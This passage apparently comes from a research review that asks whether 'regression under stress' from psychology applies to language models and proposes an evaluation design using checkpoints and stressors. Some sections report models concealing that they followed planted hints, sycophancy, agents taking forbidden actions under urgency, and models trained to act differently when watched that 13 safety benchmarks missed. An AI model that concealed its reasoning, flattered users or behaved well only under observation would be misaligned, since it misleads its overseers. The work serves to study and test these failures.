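Stress might also change whether goals or habits guide behavior. A goal-directed choice depends on what the person expects to get and how much they want it. A habit is a response to a familiar cue, and it can continue after the person has stopped wanting the result. Researchers can tell the two apart by making a reward less attractive and seeing whether people still choose it.

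In *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans* (2009), Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf had some participants hold a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while an experimenter watched and filmed them. The others used warm water. All participants then learned which choices on a screen produced which of two foods or drinks. Next, they ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. In the final test, the unstressed participants chose that food less often, while the stressed participants kept choosing it about as often as before.

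This experiment doesn't show a return to an older habit, because the stress came before the learning. The stressed participants may never have properly learned which outcome followed each choice, and they were less able to describe the connection afterward. In a second experiment, published in 2010, Schwabe and Wolf applied the stress after the learning and again found more habitual choice. This is closer to what a theory of falling back under stress requires, but both kinds of control came from the same recent training, so neither was an earlier stage to which participants could return.

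The effect has not replicated consistently. Tom Smeets and colleagues (2019) ran two studies with similar methods, and neither found that stress made participants as a group respond more habitually. In both studies, though, participants whose level of the stress hormone cortisol rose did respond more habitually. Perhaps only a strong bodily reaction produces the shift, but the experimenters couldn't assign participants to have that reaction, so those who had it may have differed from the others in other ways.

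Human habits are also difficult to create in the laboratory. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which they tried to make people's behavior more habitual through longer training, which works in rats. None of the five succeeded. A participant who keeps choosing an unwanted food in a short experiment may have formed a habit, or may instead have lost concentration or forgotten which choice leads to which food.

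## Which parts of the psychological idea apply to language models?

The idea of regression under stress combines five claims: people acquire abilities in a set order, older ways of behaving survive beneath newer ones, stress affects the whole person, the newest abilities fail first, and they return when the stress ends. Each claim has a partial counterpart in language models, but no single kind of strain on a model matches all five.

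| Part of the idea | Closest counterpart in a model | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Set order of acquisition | Base models learn skills in a similar order | Alignment training has no known fixed order |
| Old learning survives under new | Traces of earlier training often remain | A trace may be too weak to produce the behavior |
| Stress affects the whole system | Quantization alters weights throughout the model | Pressure in a conversation alters no weights |
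| Latest learning fails first | Rounding can undo recent unlearning | Failure depends more on how firmly a model holds something than on when it learned it |
| Recovery when stress ends | A new conversation starts from the same weights | A quantized copy never recovers |

### Skills have an order, but alignment has no known one

Language models learn skills in a rough order during base training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks across checkpoints of nine base models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The models first learned to copy text, then to make simple changes to words and find facts in a passage, then logic and basic world knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps. They usually learned a combined task, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after learning its parts.

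Models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. The order was consistent only when the researchers counted a task as learned at a fixed accuracy, not at a share of each model's own best score. *Language acquisition* (2023) also found a shared order on tests of grammar and other linguistic knowledge, with a correlation of 0.743 across 48 GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points.

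A model that lost these skills in reverse order, so that it could still copy text but no longer do arithmetic, would fit Jackson's theory well, but it would have lost ability rather than alignment. A base model is not an immature assistant, because it can already continue a contract, a physics paper or a quarrel between adults. Barker and colleagues could call play "more primitive" because they knew how younger children usually play, but there is no similar scale of maturity from base model to assistant.

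Developers also choose the stages of alignment training and their order. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers from opposing social groups, and the models exaggerated whichever group's opinions were more common in the data. The exaggeration was weakest when preference optimization came before reinforcement learning, and stronger when the researchers reversed the order.

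Later training stages don't steadily improve behavior either. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits that Tulu 3 models had picked up in supervised fine-tuning. Later training strengthened some and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple rule that predicted which.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested whether OLMo 3, at four public checkpoints, would follow a hint planted in a question and conceal having done so. The model followed hints most often and concealed this least after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization then made it follow hints less often and conceal doing so more. A finished model that returned to the fine-tuned checkpoint's behavior would therefore be easier to mislead but more open about following hints, so regression to an earlier stage would not be worse in every respect.

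### Old learning can leave a trace without returning

Rupa and Andy's relearning experiment lacked a comparison with models that had never seen the memorized secrets. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) included such a comparison in *Lost but not erased*, a study of speech recognition models. They trained models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad who lose their first language.

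When training switched from German to French, a model's accuracy on German fell within 4,000 steps to 25.9%, about what it scored on scrambled input (25.4%). When such models were trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English. The advantage therefore came from having learned German and not just from having learned two languages. It shrank when the researchers replaced the models' lowest layers, which process basic features of sound, with layers from a model that had never learned German.

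This is good evidence that old learning can survive even when it doesn't show in behavior. But the models needed further training on German to recover the language, and their earlier learning reduced the amount needed only modestly. Pressure from a user provides no such training, so it can bring back an old behavior only if the behavior is still intact enough for text to trigger it. Plantinga and colleagues also caution that their models don't develop as humans do, since they fixed the models' size and learning rate in advance.

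### Weakly held learning fails first

Jackson thought that the newest functions fail first because they are the least firmly organized. In a language model, the most recent learning may not be the weakest. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) found that three properties of the undamaged model predicted what it would lose first: how securely it held a task, how familiar the answer was, and how much of the answer it had to produce. The amount of damage determined how fast a model got worse, but not the order in which it lost capabilities.

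The study compares this with semantic dementia, a brain disease in which people lose unfamiliar knowledge before familiar knowledge, and the ability to name things before the ability to recognize them. On this account, a model could lose a rare fact from early in training before a common phrase learned in the final week.

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can restore text that the model had recently learned to suppress, which seems to support Jackson's order. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers an explanation other than recency, that unlearning can leave the weights in a narrow region where even a small change undoes the forgetting. The study proposes a training method that makes the forgetting less sensitive to such changes, and if recent learning can be made robust in this way, its recency is not what makes it fragile.

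*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) distinguishes what a model recently learned from the weights that store it. The researchers used fine-tuning to give models a preference for pandas through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. Two quantization methods preserved the weight changes from fine-tuning equally well but shifted the preference in opposite directions.

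Fine-tuning hadn't changed the models' output layer, but rounding only that layer to 3 bits reduced the preference from 53–56% to 41–42%. The same rounding hardly changed the base model's preference. Damage to parts of a model that fine-tuning didn't change can therefore weaken recent learning without erasing it.

### Rerunning a model's past

Regression is much easier to study in models than in people. Researchers can choose what a model learns first. If they have a checkpoint from the relevant stage of training, they can give it the same request as the finished model, as often as needed, whereas a psychoanalyst can't observe an adult patient at the age of three. Researchers can also test identical copies with and without strain, which avoids a problem with the Iowa study, where all the children played freely before they were frustrated.

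Liu, Xu and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and survey questions that most Democrats answered differently from most Republicans. Some models learned one party's answers and then the other's. They then tried to push each model toward the party it currently agreed with less. For each history, the table shows the range of flip rates across groups of models.

| Training history | Prompt says to ignore earlier instructions and give the other answer | Last training stage scaled back | Further training on the other party's answers |
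|---|---|---|---|
| Same party throughout | 1–14% | 0–6% | 20–28% |
| Balanced, then one party | 10–54% | 8–13% | 29–44% |
| One party, then the other | 2–6% | 21–59% | 35–83% |

The models in the last row were among the hardest to sway, and attributing the opposing answer to an outside source flipped only 1–5% of their answers. If pressure in a prompt brought back a model's first preference, these models should have flipped most often in the second column. Scaling back the last training stage did restore the earlier preference in many cases, but doing so partly reverses the training that replaced that preference.

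The last column somewhat supports the idea that old preferences are easier to relearn. After three stages of training, models that had once held the opposing preference flipped in 62–83% of cases, compared with 41–44% for those that had started out balanced. After two stages, the two groups differed little. The experiment used political opinions in one small model, so it doesn't show how refusal or honesty would respond. It is still one of the most direct tests of whether pressure makes a model return to what it learned first, and text alone rarely had that effect.

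### Strain that spreads and strain that ends

Lewin and his colleagues suggested that tension might make a child's whole mind less organized. The closest counterpart in language models is quantization, because it alters weights throughout a model, but its effects on refusal vary with the model and the rounding method.

A hostile message or a deadline can influence everything the model writes afterwards, but only through the text. The emotion vectors found in Claude gave no sign of a lasting state of tension. Urgency also made little difference to agents that could still see their rules and had a permitted way to finish, though a general stress response should have appeared in those agents too.

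Recovery is just as uneven. Quantization permanently replaces a model's original values with rounded ones, so rest or easier questions can't restore them. Someone can load the original model, but that replaces the damaged copy rather than repairing it.

A new conversation with no stored memory of the old one starts from the same weights, however badly the last one went. This recovery is certain, so it is not evidence of resilience. The model's behavior after a user stops pressing but continues the conversation is more informative, because the earlier pressure is still in the context.

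### Conditioning inside a context window

The closest formal link between the two fields concerns what happens within a context. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) compares different kinds of attention with theories of animal learning. Qiao trained small models to associate cues with outcomes that appeared in the same input, then tested them with versions of classic conditioning experiments.

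In a test of renewal, models saw a cue paired with an outcome in one setting, then without the outcome in another. A special token marked each setting. When the first setting returned, models with ordinary softmax attention, the kind most language models use, responded to the cue again. The response increased by 38.8% in one-layer models and 43.8% in two-layer models. These increases are "beyond summation", meaning they exclude the response expected from adding the separate effects of the cue and the setting.

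The original response can return because softmax attention keeps every earlier token available. The model's response is a weighted average,

response = Σ wᵢ × outcomeᵢ,

where outcomeᵢ is the outcome stored with an earlier token and wᵢ is the attention that the token receives. The weights add up to 1, and tokens more similar to the current one get more.

Suppose that the model's context pairs the cue with an outcome of 1 eight times in setting A, then with an outcome of 0 eight times in setting B. If the setting had no effect, the response would be 8/16, or 0.5. If each token from the matching setting instead gets four times as much attention, the response is 8/(8 + 32) = 0.2 in setting B and 32/(32 + 8) = 0.8 back in setting A. The response rises on the return to setting A because the eight original pairings, which were in the context throughout, get more weight.

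Qiao also tested a type of attention that stores everything in one memory of fixed size and corrects that memory after each error. If each correction removes 30% of an association, ten trials without the outcome leave 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the association. The original pairings are then no longer available to the model. As expected, 18 of 21 models of this type showed no renewal.

Spontaneous recovery did not appear in the main tests. For these models, the passage of time is only more tokens, and filler tokens don't favor the first set of pairings over the second. Some two-layer models seemed to recover by about 8%, but this largely disappeared once Qiao allowed for the position of the test and for responses to cues the model had never seen. After those corrections, the largest average rise across 60 models was 0.29%. In a later test, however, six models recovered by 12.4% when the filler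 was blank tokens.

These results don't show that alignment training can undergo renewal. The weights stayed fixed throughout the tests, and the behavior that returned was a response to tokens still in the context. After alignment training, the model can't attend to the training examples because they are not in its context. Anything it retains from them must be in the weights, which are a different kind of memory. The tested models also had at most two layers and lacked some standard parts of a language model.

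The results are more relevant to long conversations. A habit that a user has corrected could return if the conversation goes back to the subject or style in which it first appeared, because the model can still attend to the earlier examples.

### Neurotic machines and anxious chatbots

Researchers disagree about whether psychological terms help describe failures like these. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, uses them to find faults in software agents that navigate a grid. He defines neurosis as behavior that follows the agent's internal logic but looks counterproductive to an outside observer who sees the situation accurately.

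In one example, an agent has two equally short routes and replans at every step. A tiny rounding difference can change which route looks best, so the agent keeps switching its first move. Howard measures this fault by how often the plan flips and suggests a remedy, such as making the agent commit to a route for a few steps. He also describes a "phobia", in which a learned penalty makes an agent take long detours around a safe path. The psychological vocabulary helps to generate a list of faults, but the measurements would work equally well without it.

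*PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad et al., 2026) takes a middle position. It notes that the scientific status of psychoanalysis is disputed, and uses terms such as "repression" only as secondary analogies for parts of a program that researchers can remove and test. One such part ranks relevant memories by emotional importance. With this ranking, the agent retrieved an average of 9.3 of 10 memories that the researchers had marked as critical to a conflict, compared with 5 without it, but human raters found no significant difference in the quality of its responses.

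In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) applied the vocabulary directly to chatbots. They treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and asked about their past, relationships and failures. Claude declined the role of client. The other models' answers described training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as betrayal. Gemini expressed a worry that "beneath my safety filters, I am still just that chaotic mirror".

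The researchers also gave the models the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored from 0 to 21. They ran 25 sessions for each style of interviewer.

| Interviewer's style | Average score | Sessions in the moderate or severe human range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declines to discuss feelings | 0.00 | 0% |

Khadangi and colleagues accept that models can sound distressed because they are trained on therapy blogs and trauma memoirs and reproduce human accounts of distress when the conversation calls for them. But they argue that this doesn't explain why the same few themes keep recurring. The themes appeared as often in the first answer of a fresh chat as in the first answer of a continuous session, persisted after the interviewer contradicted them, and came up in a performance review with no therapist.

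This is good evidence that the themes are stable, but a learned script would be stable too. A model asked about its past and its failures also has little to write about except training, testing, limits and replacement. The anxiety scores support the objection more than the reply, because they dropped almost to zero when the interviewer was neutral, and a lasting state of anxiety should still have left some sign.

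This resembles what Barker and colleagues called pseudo-regression, in which a child acts like a baby but can still act her age. Writing about AI often describes a wild mind under a polite surface, so Gemini's remark about a chaotic mirror is also no evidence of a hidden base model that could emerge.

Khadangi and colleagues do not claim that the models suffer. Their method is still useful in practice, because a safety test with only a neutral interviewer would have missed the high anxiety scores and most of the emotional language. They suggest comparing base models with later checkpoints to see when the themes appear.

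### Predictions that don't depend on feelings

Several predictions from psychology still make sense for language models if "stress" means only a condition that a tester applies. One is that a model should relearn a suppressed behavior faster than an otherwise similar model that never had it. Another is that, within a conversation, an earlier pattern of behavior should return more readily when the original setting is restored than after an equal amount of unrelated text.

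Resurgence also predicts that if training teaches a model one way to complete a task and then replaces it with another, the model will tend to go back to the first when the second stops working. A model with a different history should fall back on something else, as Mowrer's rats did. The studies of blocked tasks didn't test this because they didn't control what their models had learned first.

The broadest prediction, that enough pressure of any kind will make a model behave like its base model, has the least support. It would require text to act on the whole system and undo the latest training first, and neither has been shown.

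## How should an evaluation test for regression?

To show that strain makes a model return to earlier behavior, a tester has to compare the finished model under normal conditions, the same model under strain, and an earlier checkpoint. Few published studies do this. Most studies of strain leave out the earlier checkpoint, and most studies of checkpoints measure how often each one fails, not whether the finished model under strain fails in the same way as an earlier one. The closest are Giordani's comparison of a misaligned model with its base and chat versions, and Huang and Cai's study of how 741 checkpoints yield to pressure.

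Scores can also fall for reasons other than regression. The model may have lost general ability, the labels may be noisy, a longer test may give the model more chances to fail, or the model may have detected that it was being tested. Each step in the design below helps rule out at least one of these explanations.

| Step | What the tester does | Explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Choose behaviors | Scores conduct alongside harmless tasks of similar difficulty | General loss of ability |
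| Measure checkpoints | Gives the same prompts to the base, intermediate and finished versions | A breakdown that only looks like a return |
| Apply a stressor | Uses several strengths in separate runs of equal length, plus a neutral version | More chances to fail; partly, noticing the test |
| Compare in pairs | Counts changes in both directions on the same prompts | Label noise |
| Remove the stressor | Tests again, with and without the earlier text in view | Permanent loss of ability |

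### Choosing what to measure

A single score, such as the refusal rate, can't distinguish a return to an earlier checkpoint's behavior from other kinds of decline. It is better to measure several behaviors, including some that improved in training and some that got worse, because a return would reverse both kinds of change. The scores that Yang, Zehr and colleagues published for OLMo 3 7B show what such a reversal would look like.

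| Measure of sycophancy | Base model | Finished model | Change if the model returned to base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when rebutted | 78.4% | 67.9% | +10.5 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 71.6% | 93.5% | −21.9 |
| Flatters the user in personal matters | 52.9% | 86.8% | −33.9 |

A stressor that raised all three rates would make the model more sycophantic without making it more like its base.

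Harmless tasks show whether the model can still follow instructions at all. For example, an agent with a rule against emailing outsiders could also have a rule to put a project number in every subject line. If it starts breaking both rules, it may be making more mistakes in general.

Scores from different kinds of test aren't directly comparable, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, correct for this with the formula

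share of ability kept = (accuracy after damage − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on two tests. The first has yes-or-no questions, so chance is 50% and the model has lost two thirds of its accuracy above chance. The second requires the model to write its own answers, so chance is close to zero and it has lost about a quarter. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which abilities a model loses first when it is damaged. Nine of the differences shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks with the same answer format.

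Strict formats can also make a model look worse than it is. When damaged models had to write each answer twice, separated by a comma, 83% of the replies marked wrong had broken the format, and most of those still contained the correct answer. A tester who recognizes refusals by a fixed phrase could similarly mistake an unusually worded refusal for compliance.

### Choosing the earlier checkpoint

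Only a few open model families have enough published checkpoints for a full test. The table lists the models used by Liu, Sun and colleagues; by Yang, Zehr and colleagues; and in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026).

| Family | Size (billions of weights) | Published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 | Base training (up to 13 billion) and each stage of alignment training |
| OLMo 3 and 3.1 | 7 and 32 | Base training (7 billion) and each stage of alignment training |
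| Tülu 3 | 8 | Each stage of alignment training, starting from the Llama 3.1 base |
| SmolLM3 | 3 | Base model and each stage of alignment training |
| Pythia | 0.4 to 12 | Base training only |
| LLM360 Amber and Crystal | 7 | Base training |

*Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 published checkpoints for one model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses six checkpoints from partway through the training of OLMo 2 7B's Instruct version. With checkpoints like these six, a tester could look for regression to an earlier stage of alignment training as well as to the base model.

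Testers need to check that a checkpoint is an ancestor of the finished model. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares 21 checkpoints from seven lines of models, notes that the fine-tuned InternLM2 comes from internlm2-base-7b, not internlm2-7b, which had additional pretraining. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the developers of OLMo 2 made the 7- and 13-billion-parameter base models by merging several training runs, so neither has a single predecessor at the merge.

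*EvoLM* (2025) cautions that a checkpoint saved partway through a long training run performs worse than a model given a complete, shorter run on the same amount of data. This matters if a tester uses the checkpoint to represent a model that finished a shorter run, but less in a test of reversion, where the tester wants to know what this particular model used to do.

Whether a return to an earlier checkpoint's behavior would do harm also depends on the checkpoint. Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 7B on the AILuminate benchmark, where the unsafe rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% for the finished model. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) found that signs of power-seeking and related behavior in OLMo 3 became more common after supervised fine-tuning, but were rarer in the finished model than before the increase.

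A tester should name the checkpoint before seeing the strained model's results, because one of the 267 available checkpoints will probably resemble the strained model by chance.

### Applying one stressor at several strengths

If a stressor causes a change, the size of the change should usually depend on the stressor's strength. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this by raising the cost of following rules. They trained a model on documents about a charter for choosing the crews of trading ships, then fine-tuned it on examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. The model kept following the charter as the price of doing so rose. Another version, fine-tuned with 2% of the examples favoring the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, followed the charter much less as the price rose. A test at a single price would not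 have shown this decline.

Each strength of pressure needs its own run from a fresh start. If the pressure rises within a single run, as in PropensityBench, the model faces the strongest pressure after it has already had the most chances to fail. The neutral version should have the same number of turns and the same obstacles, without the pressure. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) used such a control in conversations where users changed what they wanted. Accuracy fell when the added turns contained further changes, but not when they repeated an earlier turn.

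The test should also use several wordings of the same pressure. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, pressed models to accept a false answer and then asked the question again. Llama 3.2 3B gave the correct answer in 24 of 300 cases after their standard script, which ended in an appeal to authority, and in 32 of 47 cases after ordinary disagreement. A tester who uses only one script could therefore mistake an effect of its wording for a property of the model.

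Applying the stressor to the earlier checkpoint is also useful, since that checkpoint may be even more sensitive to it. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), misleading context lowered the accuracy of base models in three families by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5%, and that of their finished versions by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5%. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that a contradictory belief swayed most base models at least as easily as their finished versions, but the finished version of Qwen3-8B agreed with such beliefs 18.1% more than its base.

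Alignment training can also change how a model responds to strain. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) gave OLMo 3.1 32B prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmless requests. With more of these examples, the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning complied with more harmful requests, but the checkpoints from preference optimization and reinforcement learning did not. The earlier checkpoint's behavior without strain is still the reference for deciding whether the finished model has reverted to earlier behavior. Comparing both checkpoints under strain shows whether later training made the model more resistant.

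### Comparing the same prompts

Labels can change even when nothing important has happened, as Kaya's 8-bit copies showed. A tester should run the same prompts under normal and strained conditions and count the label changes in each direction. In Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama 3.2 3B, there were 54 prompts out of 400 on which the original complied and the 4-bit copy didn't, and 13 on which the reverse happened. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests.

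For a paired test at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, the number of prompts required is approximately

n = 7.85 × d / δ²,

where d is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction and δ is the net shift to detect. In Kaya's test, d was 67/400, or 0.1675. If d stayed the same, detecting a shift of 10 points would take about 130 prompts, a shift of 5 points about 530, and a shift of 3 points about 1,460. Without pairing, detecting a fall in compliance from 45% to 40% would take about 1,530 different prompts in each condition.

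Ten answers to one prompt provide less evidence than one answer to each of ten prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Small tests can also mislead. Kaya first used 150 prompts to check whether adding the 4-bit rounding error to Qwen2.5-3B at full precision had the same effect as using the real 4-bit copy. The two models are almost the same, but the measured shifts were 0.7 and 4.7 points. With all 562 prompts, the shifts were 4.8 and 6.2 points.

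A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the model is unaffected. To show that, Kaya required the whole 90% interval for the shift to lie within 5 points of zero. With the same d and no true shift, a test needs about 570 prompts for an 80% chance of meeting this standard.

### Measuring how far a model has gone back

The following index is only an illustration, not an established measure. It treats a model's scores on several behaviors as a list of numbers, or profile. F is the profile of the finished model in calm conditions, E that of the earlier checkpoint, and S that of the finished model under strain. The index is

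R = (S − F)·(E − F) / |E − F|².

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and |E − F|² is the sum of the squared differences between E and F. R is 0 if the model hasn't moved toward the earlier checkpoint and 1 if it has moved the full distance. A negative value means it has moved away.

Suppose that the scores for refusal and honesty are F = (0.95, 0.90), E = (0.35, 0.60) and S = (0.75, 0.88). Then S − F = (−0.20, −0.02) and E − F = (−0.60, −0.30), so

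R = (0.12 + 0.006) / (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.28.

The model has moved 28% of the way back. However, R leaves out any change in other directions, which is

remainder = (S − F) − R × (E − F) = (−0.032, +0.064).

If the model had moved 28% of the way back toward the earlier checkpoint and changed in no other way, it would have scored about 0.78 for refusal and 0.82 for honesty. It refused slightly less than that and was more honest. The difference between those scores and its actual scores has a length of 0.07, compared with 0.20 for the whole change, so in this case most of the change is in the direction of the earlier checkpoint.

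Suppose a second model has the same calm and strained scores, and therefore the same harm, but its earlier checkpoint scored E = (0.97, 0.50). That checkpoint refused slightly more often than the finished model but was much less honest. R is then 0.004/0.1604, or about 0.02, so almost all of the change is in the remainder and very little of it is a return to the earlier checkpoint's behavior.

Real scores can give a negative R. If a stressor raised all three of OLMo 3's sycophancy rates by 5 points, R relative to the base model would be −0.13.

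R becomes unreliable when the two checkpoints have similar scores. For a single behavior, an error of 2 points in the strained score changes R by only 0.03 if the checkpoints are 60 points apart, but by 1 if they are 2 points apart. R also depends on which behaviors the tester includes, so the tester should also choose those before seeing the results.

Even an R of 1 with no remainder would not prove reversion, because two models can refuse different requests at the same rate. Testers therefore need to compare results prompt by prompt, as Huang and Cai did.

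Testers can also compare the probabilities that models assign to each token. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) defines "base-favored tokens" as tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. If strain causes reversion, it should make these tokens in particular more likely. The turn-by-turn comparison from *Drift No More?* could also use an earlier checkpoint as its reference.

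Such comparisons need a control for general uncertainty. Giordani compared how three versions of a Qwen model would continue the phrase "I wish I could". The chat version strongly favored words such as "help", while the base and misaligned versions spread their predictions over many words, including "control" and "erase". But a model that only became less certain would also spread its predictions. For changes to the weights, Kaya's random disturbances of matched size could provide this control.

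### Removing the stressor

If good behavior returns after the strain ends, the model can't have permanently lost the ability to behave well. A test for this recovery is more informative if the earlier pressure stays in the conversation.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a user repeatedly push a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdraw the pressure. The remaining effect is

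lasting effect = probability of the wrong answer after the reset − its probability in a clean conversation.

Qwen2.5-1.5B still assigned the wrong answer a probability 0.50 higher than in a clean conversation on one set of questions and 0.63 higher on another. Shnaidman tested seven models on both sets and counted how many of the 14 combinations returned to nearly clean behavior.

| What happened after the pressure | Combinations that recovered |
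|---|---|
| User took back the claim, system message canceled it, or model checked itself | 2–3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| Restatement of the facts of the task replaced it | 12 of 14 |
| Pressure deleted from the context | 14 of 14 |

Recovery after deletion is expected and mainly confirms that the test works.

Whether a model yields to a false answer and whether it recovers afterward are separate properties. Dutta and colleagues saved each conversation at the moment a model accepted a false answer, then ran several independent continuations from that point so that one test couldn't affect another. Llama 3.2 3B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted the false answer about equally often, in 95.8% and 92.5% of eligible cases. When asked again in the same conversation, Llama answered correctly in 8% of those cases and DeepSeek in all of them.

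A later test with Llama used the same final question each time and changed only the conversation history. The model answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when it saw the full conversation. When a neutral acknowledgment replaced the pressure, it answered correctly in 42, so it could still answer most of the questions.

### Predictions worth borrowing from psychology

A test of Jackson's idea that the newest functions fail first has to separate how recently a model learned something from how securely it holds it. Wang and Bagci measured security by the margin between the probabilities of the correct answer and the best wrong one. Margins accounted for a median of 63% of the differences in how early tasks failed. A tester could teach two copies of a model the same two behaviors in opposite orders, check that the margins are similar, and then apply the same stressor to both. If recency matters,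 each copy should lose the more recently learned behavior first.

The renewal experiments on animals suggest that a change of setting can bring back behavior that training has removed. A tester could teach a model a harmless habit in setting A, train it away in setting B, and then test the model in A, B and a new setting C. The settings might be different languages or sets of tools. If models behave like the animals, the habit should return most in A, less in C and least in B. Testing a copy that never learned the habit would show whether the setting alone produces it.

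The prediction that behavior recovers when strain ends needs qualifying, because Shnaidman's results suggest that behavior often does not recover while the earlier pressure remains in the context.

An evaluation should identify each stage of a model by its checkpoint and scores, so that others can check the claim. It shouldn't use labels from psychology, such as "childish".

Scores from human questionnaires are also a poor substitute for observed behavior. In Baines and colleagues' main test, changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples reduced the share of choices that followed the charter from 90% to 13%. A questionnaire about values would have missed this change, because in ordinary chat the answers from both versions of the model showed about equal knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to favor following rules over making a profit.

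### Combining stressors

Stressors often occur together in real use, and their joint effect may be larger than the sum of their separate effects. A factorial design tests every combination of stressors. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) combined three levels of quantization, three levels of pruning (removing weights) and a recovery step that was on or off. This gave 18 versions of each of four models, or 72 in all. Another 48 runs tested whether the order of the steps mattered.

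A test of regression could start with two levels each of precision, user pressure and conversation length, which makes eight combinations. For any two stressors, the interaction is

interaction = effect of A when B is present − effect of A when B is absent.

In Ying and colleagues' study of missing rules, urgency raised the rate of forbidden actions by 1.3 points when the agents could see their rules and by 11.4 points when they couldn't, an interaction of 10.1 points. Testing urgency only with the rules visible would have made it look almost harmless.

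Interactions take more data to detect than single effects because an interaction is a difference between two differences, each with its own error. If those errors are independent and equally large, detecting an interaction takes about twice as many prompts as detecting a single effect of the same size. Testing a few combinations thoroughly is therefore often more useful than testing many with too few prompts.

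### Noticing the test and the limits of simulated pressure

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, which would hide the effect of strain. It may also treat the scenario as fiction and break rules it would otherwise follow. Either reaction could be mistaken for an effect of the stressor if the strained version of a scenario looks more artificial than the calm one. Finished models may also recognize tests more often than their base versions, which would distort the comparison between checkpoints.

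Human ratings of realism help only partly, because a model may detect signs of a test in a scenario that people find plausible. Raters gave Petrova and Burden's scenarios an average of 4.35 out of 5 for clarity and 3.86 for plausibility. The plausibility score was lower partly because some scenarios were deliberate attacks.

An evaluation can check whether awareness of being tested affects the results by running both the calm and strained versions with and without a statement that the scenario is a test. If the statement changes the effect of strain, the results depend on what the model believes about its situation. If it doesn't, awareness may still matter, because the model may have recognized the test in every version. Sehwag and colleagues used messages about reduced monitoring as a stressor, but these don't provide this check because they change both the pressure and the model's information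 about oversight.

Standard benchmarks may not reveal that a model behaves differently when it is watched. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) trained models to do this and ran 13 safety benchmarks on them. Scores for truthfulness, sycophancy and refusing harmless requests were the same as before the training. Some other scores moved by a few points, but this was visible only in a comparison of the same items before and after.

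A tester can run a model under real compression, a full context or a token limit, but a threat of replacement usually exists only as text. Tests that use such a threat therefore usually measure how the model responds to a description of pressure.

Tests built from real incidents avoid some of this artificiality, and OpenAI found that improving its model's results on such tests also led to safer behavior in use. But OpenAI cautions that a replayed run may not repeat the original misconduct, because the model's output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A tester would need to replay each incident many times, with and without the suspected stressor, to find out whether the stressor caused the misconduct.
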